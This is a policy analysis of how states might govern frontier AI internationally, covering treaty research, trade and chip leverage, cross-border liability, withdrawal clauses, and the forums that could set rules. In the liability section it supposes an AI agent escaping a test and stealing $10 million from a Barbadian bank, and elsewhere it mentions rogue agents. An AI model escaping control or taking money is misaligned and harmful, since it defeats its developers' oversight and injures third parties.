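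The strategic problem states face also varies with the rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and the setting of standards as a coordination problem. Coordination problems are the easiest to solve because no state gains by departing from what the others do. This helps explain why governments settled on similar dates for moving to post-quantum encryption without a treaty.

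### Evidence from real treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the quantitative research on what treaties achieve. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explained in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 of these studies reported enough detail for the statistical analysis, and the project covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

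Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, with or without enforcement. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for violating them.

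Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to do better. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force, so the attention around a negotiation may matter more than the legal duty.

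Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, most of the AI declarations of 2026 will achieve little. There are several reasons for caution:

- States choose which treaties to join. If they accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, the penalties may not be the cause of their compliance.
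- The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero. A trivial effect in a huge data set can therefore score higher than an important one in a small data set.
- The review covered only treaties among more than two countries. That leaves out the American–Soviet arms treaties, which are probably the best precedents for limits on AI.
- A treaty against a rare disaster is very hard to evaluate, since nobody can count the nuclear wars it prevented.

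*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the study's published plan, already listed enforcement among the comparisons to make. The researchers therefore probably did not pick out the finding on enforcement after seeing the results, which makes it more credible. Inspections may still matter despite the finding on oversight. They may change little on their own, but no government can punish a violation that nobody has detected.

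### Trade, technology and money

Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol as their example of successful enforcement. Its parties agreed to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later to stop exporting to them. Each new member shrank the market outside the protocol, which made staying out more expensive. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol.

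For AI, trade measures would mean refusing to buy AI services from companies in states that stayed out of an agreement. This could persuade a country to join if its AI companies depend on foreign customers. It would be unlikely to persuade the United States, because members that gave up American AI would lose many of the best products. AI models are also harder to stop at the border than goods such as refrigerators, because they are files. Trade measures look more promising for synthesis screening, since custom DNA and the machines that make it are physical goods.

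Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The offer could sway a government that wanted reactors more than bombs. South Korea, for example, ratified in 1975 while it was trying to buy a Canadian reactor, although it was also under American pressure. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their restrictions even though India had never joined the treaty, which made the reward for joining look less exclusive.

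The equivalent reward for AI would be access to the most capable models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline, as KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences.

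The United States could offer its AI models to allies without leading developers of their own, and ask them to adopt safety rules in return. But if it can withdraw access at will, those allies have a reason to build their own models. President Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He also promised more money for French AI as insurance. Offering access would do little to influence China, which already has capable models.

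Simsek and a co-author argue that legal scholars have concentrated on penalties and neglected rewards. One practical advantage of rewards is that states have to opt in to receive them, so governments can make inspections a condition from the start.

Chip export controls are the strongest lever over countries that want large data centres but cannot make the chips. For example, G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to phase out Chinese equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it with the support of the US and UAE governments. A country that exports chips could demand safety inspections in the same way.

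China is a harder case. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, mainly to slow it down. The controls would become a bargaining tool only if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits that inspectors could check. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept limits. The offer would also lose value as Chinese chips improve. Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that the United States cannot easily replace, but both rely on it for security.

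In November 2026 Macron suggested making market access depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. He said in a video message, reported by dpa-AFX, that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by then. The proposal targets companies more than states and could influence Google and Meta, which did not sign at launch. The EU's AI Act already sets similar conditions on market access.

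A large market such as the EU could get developers to meet the condition. If Norway or Bahrain imposed it alone, developers might launch their products elsewhere. The United States might also retaliate. In 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. And if a company only had to endorse some principles, it could sign and change nothing. A stricter condition, such as a completed independent evaluation, would accomplish more, but it still would not cover a model that the developer never sells.

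Many poorer states have no frontier developers to restrain, but they lack the means to carry out their duties. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial pledges. The closing declaration of the November summit in Barbados names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. The fund could pay for staff who receive incident alerts, or for tests in local languages. It might bring many states into an agreement, but not the United States or China, which would be paying into it. Tying the money to the costs of meeting specific duties, as the ozone fund does, could strengthen the new fund.

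### Who pays for harm abroad

At the same summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She thought it should. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and takes $10 million from a bank in Bridgetown.

The bank could try to sue in the United States. Legal experts expect lawsuits against the company that created an agent, the one that deployed it or the one that was breached, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). Business leaders disagree about who should pay. Steve Cahillane, who runs the food company Kraft Heinz, wants developers to take much more responsibility, while Amin Vahdat of Google compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable for what people do with their machines.

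Barbados would struggle to bring a claim against the American government. Under general international law, a state is responsible for its own conduct and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from its territory. It would probably not be responsible for a private company's accident that officials knew nothing about.

Space law is much more generous to victims. Under the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless and a private company owned it. The victim's government can claim through diplomatic channels without first going through foreign courts. If talks fail for a year, either side can request a three-member commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

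States have formally used the convention only once. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million, less than half the cost of the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

If a similar treaty covered AI, the United States would compensate Barbados without any proof of carelessness and could then recover the money from the company. American officials would have a good reason to insist on careful testing and insurance. There are difficulties, however:

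- A rocket launch is easy to see and trace. An agent might use an American model, run on servers in Ireland and take instructions from a customer in Brazil, so the treaty would have to say which state pays.
- If a thief deliberately told the agent to rob the bank, it seems odd for the developer's government to pay. If it never pays in such cases, developers will blame thieves.
- Once a developer has published its weights, anyone can alter the model, and it may be impossible to prove where an agent came from.

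The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability for damage from falling space debris when few countries launched spacecraft and either could be hit by the other's debris. With AI, the United States would expect to pay far more claims than Barbados. It might accept a treaty that also made China pay for damage by Chinese AI agents, or one that capped payments. Another option is a common fund, like the international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance runs out. Companies that receive oil shipped by sea contribute to those funds. AI developers could contribute to a similar one, so that victims would not have to wait while governments argued about blame.

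Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent losses it could afford to pay, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. It has no extra financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times larger than one that would bankrupt it.

Mottley also wants her government to buy AI systems only if it has the right to switch them off. That is a sensible contract term, but it would not have saved the bank, because Barbados never bought the AI agent that robbed it.

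### Leaving, and ending the agreement

A government may refuse to join a treaty it can never leave, especially one on a fast-changing technology. But if leaving is too easy, the other members cannot rely on the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most have provisions for a state that wants to leave early.

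| Agreement | Terms for leaving | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice, no reason needed, from the end of 1934 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months' notice, for extraordinary events | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not recognise its exit |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events | United States in 2002 |
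| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate | One year's notice, after three years | United States in 2020 and again in 2026 |
| MIRI draft on superintelligence | 12 months' notice | Proposal |
| Finke's proposal | Four months' notice, for extraordinary events | Proposal |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state can still stop complying. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, three years before the treaty expired.

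Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and includes a withdrawal clause in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a four-month notice period would let members leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

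His proposed agreement would last five years. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

The five-year term would make joining easier for a government that doubts the danger. Finke considers several other ways to decide when to relax the limits, each with a weakness. Experts could judge when AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept their verdict. A long period without serious incidents would be easy to check, but it would be weak evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

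A fixed end date has its own problem because developers can prepare for it. A company that expected the limits to lapse could collect chips, data and new methods in the final year, then start training as soon as the limits ended. Inspectors would have to monitor those preparations as well as the training.

The weakest part of Finke's plan is that the limits would end if the members disagreed, even if the danger had not changed. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. A safer rule would keep the limits in force until a large majority, including both the United States and China, voted to relax them. Fewer governments would sign up to that rule, but any member that could no longer accept it could still use the four-month exit.

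## Which forums could make the rules

States would need a forum to negotiate Finke's agreement before any organisation could run it. The same proposal can pass in one forum and fail in another. American opposition did not stop the ILO's platform convention, but would have blocked it under the consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Five questions help to compare forums:

- Who takes part? A limit on training frontier models needs the United States and China. A duty to report incidents also needs the countries where the harm might happen.
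- How does it decide? Consensus lets one state stop everybody. A majority can outvote that state, but usually can't make it join.
- How fast does it work?
- Does its output bind anyone?
- What expertise does it have? Governments that cannot test models themselves have to rely on what companies tell them.

Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, task complexity would grow 11- to 64-fold during a two-year negotiation. Negotiators in a slow forum can still agree on lasting duties and procedures, but they should leave test methods and thresholds to people who can revise them quickly.

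### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has two standing bodies on AI, the scientific panel and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which restricts both to civilian AI. The United States let the Assembly adopt this resolution without a vote in August 2025, but opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly appointed them with 117 states voting in favour and the United States and Paraguay voting against.

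The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that pre-release tests miss certain abilities, but it cannot recommend a law requiring better tests.

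Since July the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published a preliminary report and at least two shorter briefs. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in appeared 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is very fast for the UN. One reason is that the panel's findings need no UN approval. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the IPCC, the climate panel, line by line, which takes longer but makes it harder for them to disown the results afterwards.

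The brief on the break-in also suggested that AI safety may now be a matter of collective security as well as one for companies. Collective security is the UN's original purpose, so governments that accept this idea would have a reason to bring AI incidents to the Security Council.

The second brief came out the day before the Bridgetown summit. It deals with countries' capacity to test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). A developer in California is unlikely to notice a safeguard that fails only in a Caribbean creole.

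The panel synthesises existing research and has no right to inspect developers. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's preliminary report as calling the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic". The panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Many governments in a universal forum would therefore be unable to check the claims they were voting on.

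The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

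The meeting's formal product was a non-binding summary by its two chairs. In his opening speech, Guterres had asked for more, calling for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

In the consultations before the UN Global Dialogue, most groups that sent written submissions ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A UN text that dealt only with catastrophic risk would probably lose the support of many governments. They are more likely to accept safety rules in exchange for money and computing power, and the money would have to come mostly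 from countries that already have both.

### The Bridgetown summit and what Guterres leaves behind

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". He wanted shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation of advanced models; and support for countries that cannot do these things alone.

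Reports differ on how much Guterres expected states to do within a year. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) both say he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks in that time. The UN's own news service, which allAfrica republished, also quotes him asking states to "begin discussions". He seems to have made both requests, and governments that dislike the idea will probably cite the second.

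Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it was not a treaty or a regulation (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Guterres said he did not assume that one model would suit every country, according to WAM (2026). The summit excluded military uses, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome.

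As Gill describes it, the framework sounds much like the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in 2023, a voluntary guide that organisations adapt to their needs. An international version could still help, because if Kenya and Norway tested models in comparable ways and used the same terms, they could rely on each other's results. The promise of independent oversight goes further, but Guterres did not settle who would provide it, and an overseer would have little to enforce if the guidance is voluntary.

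The summit's call to action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors that several countries would share. Countries also need people who can act on an alert about a rogue agent. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

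Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. On the day of the summit, states had not yet selected his successor, whom he promised to advise to make AI a priority. The new Secretary-General will inherit a call that binds nobody, a network of 27 centres for AI training and advice, a proposed fund, and a calendar:

- In May 2027 the second Global Dialogue meets in New York. The panel will present its next annual report, and the Dialogue's chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. This is the nearest thing to a negotiation in the current UN process.
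- In September 2027 the Assembly opens its 82nd session, during which it will review the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. It may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.
- In November 2027 Guterres's year runs out.

The timing works well because the Assembly could adopt a framework during the same session as the review. But the review could also weaken or end the panel. The 2025 resolution provides no new budget, and the secretariat has to work within existing resources and voluntary contributions.

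A Secretary-General can convene governments and embarrass them, but cannot make them negotiate. The Security Council recommends candidates for the job, so the United States and China can each veto a first or second term. Guterres could speak bluntly in Bridgetown partly because he was leaving, and his successor may be more careful.

### What the smaller groups have produced

The **G7** works faster than the UN. Its members began the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by the end of October had agreed on 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code covers testing models, reporting incidents and protecting weights from theft. Much of what governments signed in 2026 was therefore already in it.

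The G7 had no staff to follow up, so it gave that job to the **OECD**, a research and policy organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. The OECD designed a questionnaire on how companies apply the code and published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025. Readers can compare the companies' answers, but nobody checks whether they are true.

The OECD's 2019 principles on AI were the first that governments had agreed, but its largest contribution may be its definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use versions of it. A shared definition matters because countries whose laws cover different systems will struggle to recognise each other's tests.

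The **G20** adds China, India, Brazil and other large economies. In 2019 its leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so China and the United States have endorsed the same general text. The G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The United States holds the presidency in 2026 and is due to host the leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. It has organised the year around lighter regulation, energy supplies and new technologies, which makes a commitment to safety rules unlikely.

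Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. It hosted the first AI Safety Summit and runs one of the best-equipped government institutes for testing AI models, so it could try to put shared testing methods on the agenda. The United States could still block any proposal it opposes, but a request for comparable test results is more likely to succeed than one for limits on training.

The **AI summits** that began at Bletchley Park have no secretariat or charter, and each host chooses the theme. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed an agreement at Bletchley that acknowledged the need for international action (eNCA). China and the United States both signed. That meeting also led to the scientific report that Bengio chairs. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments. The 2025 summit in Paris focused more on investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

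India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026. Guterres told the delegates that a few wealthy countries or billionaires should not decide the future of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with few specific duties. Over four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and catastrophic risk was no longer central to the agenda. Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

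The **network of AI safety institutes** does the most technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint tests of the same models, including one in ten languages and one on agents. These tests show where careful teams get different results because they set up the test differently, a problem governments need to solve before any treaty can depend on a test score. In late 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and evaluation. China is not a member, and the institutes have no power to give companies orders.

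**Standards bodies** include both China and the United States. Engineers from the two rivals and dozens of other countries sit on the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify a developer under it without testing whether the developer's model could help someone make a weapon.

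A final draft normally passes at ISO if two thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country cannot block it. A standard usually takes about three years, and European bodies writing standards for the AI Act missed their original 2025 deadline. But a finished standard can have more force than a summit declaration, because World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on suitable international standards where they exist, with exceptions for purposes such as national security.

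China wants its own forum, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a **World AI Cooperation Organization** with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated purposes are to cooperate on developing AI and to align national rules more closely. The proposal did not specify how members would vote or whether their decisions would be binding. A year later President Xi Jinping opened a Shanghai conference attended by representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations. The first three points of the resulting statement concern innovation, wider use of AI and open-source development (EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)).

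The United States has preferred agreements among partners. In November 2026 it and eight others agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. As described, this supply-chain pact protects AI from a rival but does not make models safer. It may still matter for safety later, because governments that already know where chips and chip-making machines go would find it easier to verify a limit on their use.

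### Everyone, a small club, two powers or each state alone

**Universal rules** have the best claim to legitimacy. An agent that escapes from an American company can do damage in Barbados, so Barbadians can reasonably expect a say in the precautions. Countries are also more likely to accept inspections, pass laws and report incidents under rules they helped write. The Assembly decides most matters by majority, so a single country cannot block a decision, as the vote on the panel showed.

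China supports this approach, at least in public. At the Dialogue, its ambassador called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building. He also defended each country's right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides (Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026)). This position wins China support among poorer states, where it wants to sell its technology. China has given up little so far by taking it, because capacity-building places no limits on Chinese developers.

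A majority of states can adopt a treaty, but it cannot make the others join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined it. An AI treaty adopted over American and Chinese objections would likewise lack the members that matter most.

**A small club** of governments could set rules first and let others join later. The Financial Action Task Force is probably the best precedent. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with suspicion. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. An AI club could start with governments that have competent testing institutes, agree on a testing method within months, and refuse to recognise tests that did not follow it.

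The task force worked because every country needs access to its founders' banks. A club that included the United States would have similar leverage through chips and models. Without the United States, it would have to rely on access to its members' markets. According to Global Issues, 32 countries had backed the Call for Control by 20 November, and they include few leading developers. Outsiders may also see the club as a cartel, particularly if its standards suit its members' companies.

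**A US–China deal first** makes sense because the two countries have so much of the technology. The UN panel found that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025 and 15% was in China, so a limit that both accepted would cover 90% of it. There are precedents for two rivals settling the main terms before inviting other countries to join. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 states signed it.

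If the United States and China agreed, they could also take their deal to the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. The Council used this power in 2004 in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A resolution adopting the deal would still need nine of 15 votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Other countries might reasonably resent rules that two governments wrote for them.

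But the United States and China have no such deal at present. They moved further apart over the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Their later agreement on an incident channel was vague. Everyone else would be unwise to wait for them. Work on testing and alerts can go ahead in other forums, and would be useful to both countries if they ever agreed.

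The United States favors **national control** with no global authority. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Indian summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. In its 2025 action plan, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and had given Chinese companies a chance to shape standards for surveillance.

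There is a respectable argument for leaving the rules to national governments. They have courts, police and voters who can remove them, and an international AI authority would have none of these. A mistake in a treaty affects everybody and is harder to undo than a bad national rule, which a government can repeal quickly. If countries try different rules, others can see what works. And since most frontier developers are in two countries, good laws in those two would achieve much of what a global body would be set up to do.

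The argument depends on those laws existing, and the United States has so far relied mainly on a voluntary accord. It also leaves out people abroad, such as Barbadians, who cannot vote against the American government after a disaster in America as Americans can. Its least convincing suggestion is that a world regulator is the only alternative. Guterres's framework would not be one, and the United States has agreed to an incident channel with China and a supply-chain pact with eight partners. In practice, the United States opposes central authority more than it opposes cooperation, which leaves room for agreements on alerts and test methods.

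### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Many people who follow these talks doubt that any of this will happen before a disaster. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes the claim more cautiously, arguing that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. History partly supports this claim.

| Agreement | Crisis beforehand | Time to an agreed text |
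|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 8 months |
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents, 1986 | Chernobyl | 5 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | More than 5 years, with an annex still unfinished |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None comparable | Less than 3 years from the first draft |

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a crisis is not strictly necessary, and COVID-19 shows that one is not sufficient, since it killed millions of people and governments are still arguing about the annex. Four cases cannot prove much, and someone else could pick different ones. The ozone treaty is also hard to classify, because scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, while governments were already negotiating.

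The two quick agreements were both driven by fear, but they were also narrow, and neither required a government to give up a weapon or an industry. The nuclear negotiators could also work from guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had issued in early 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, raised questions about money, patents and the sharing of samples, which the emergency did not make easier to settle.

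The summer of 2026 was a small test of the crisis theory for AI. The Call for Control, the White House Accord, the US–China channel, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit all followed within about four months of two break-ins that killed nobody. None of the texts is binding, which suggests that a scare this small leads to modest commitments, though the incidents were probably not the only cause.

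Waiting for something worse is a bad plan because the first catastrophe may be too large to learn from. Frightened governments also write poor rules, and might blame each other. Beforehand, they can draft the text, agree on definitions and train the people who would carry out the rules. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, is more hopeful and considers that governments already have the roadmap. If so, they still lack a legal draft that ministers could sign during a crisis.

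### An agency modelled on the IAEA

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, and Guterres said he was open to the idea. A UN advisory body then studied it and decided in 2024 not to recommend such an agency yet. It instead proposed measures including an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office. It left open the possibility of a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

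Any inspectorate would have difficulty counting chips and detecting hidden training runs. The IAEA's history raises separate questions about how an agency gets its powers. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957. If an AI agency took as long, starting now, it would open in mid-2030.

In its early years the IAEA mostly helped countries use nuclear technology. Accepting its inspections became a general duty only through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. An AI agency could likewise open before states agree on a treaty. It might begin by comparing test methods, training staff from poorer countries and receiving incident reports, then take on inspections if states later agreed on limits for it to check.

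The IAEA's voting rules are also worth copying. Its board of 35 states decides most questions by majority, so a country under suspicion cannot block a finding against itself. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets the United States and China block inspections.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its findings, and the United States and China both have vetoes there. The Council can put pressure on Iran, but it could not do the same to an American or Chinese developer whose government chose to protect it. If an AI agency copied the IAEA, the Council could not enforce the agency's findings against any of the five states with vetoes, including the two that matter most for frontier AI. The agency could still publish its findings, which might embarrass a government but would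 not stop a training run.

Trager and other researchers proposed a different model in 2023, based partly on civil aviation. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforced common safety standards. Members would restrict trade in AI products and components with countries that failed certification. The organisation would need fewer inspectors because national regulators would deal with the companies, and penalties would not depend on the Security Council. However, every country with a frontier developer would need a competent regulator. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier models, so it might not be certified at first.

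For now, the case for an agency that provides services is much stronger than the case for one that polices AI training. A service agency could start under existing UN bodies or among the AI safety institutes at little cost, and governments would find out whether they trusted its technical work before giving it any power over them.

### How the forums compare

The scores below run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), and they are judgements about each forum's usual practice.

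- **Members:** 3 means the United States, China and most other countries; 2 means both powers but not most others; 1 means at least one of the two is missing.
- **Decisions:** 3 means no single state can stop the rest; 2 means a few states can; 1 means any member can.
- **Speed:** 3 means under a year; 2 means one to three years; 1 means about three years or longer.
- **Force:** 3 means the output binds states; 2 means it binds if a law or contract adopts it; 1 means it is voluntary.
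- **Expertise:** 3 means specialists do the work; 2 means the forum can call on them; 1 means it has little technical support.

The table leaves out China's proposed organisation because the 2025 proposal gave too little detail to score it. It also leaves out the supply-chain pact because the pact has a different purpose. A new agency's scores would depend on its founding treaty.

Adding up the columns would be misleading, since a 3 for expertise cannot make up for China's absence from a deal on training limits. The scores are more useful for deciding which forum should do which job. The institutes could develop tests, and standards bodies could turn the stable parts of those tests into standards that the United States and China both help to write. Reporting duties belong at the UN, because any country could be harmed. Limits on training depend on the United States and China, and only the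 Security Council could quickly extend them to all other countries.

| Forum | Members | Decisions | Speed | Force | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, with the panel and Dialogue | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| UN Security Council | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| G7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| OECD | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| G20 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI summits | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 1 | Makes no rules | 3 | 1 | 3 |
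| ISO and IEC | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| US–China talks | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
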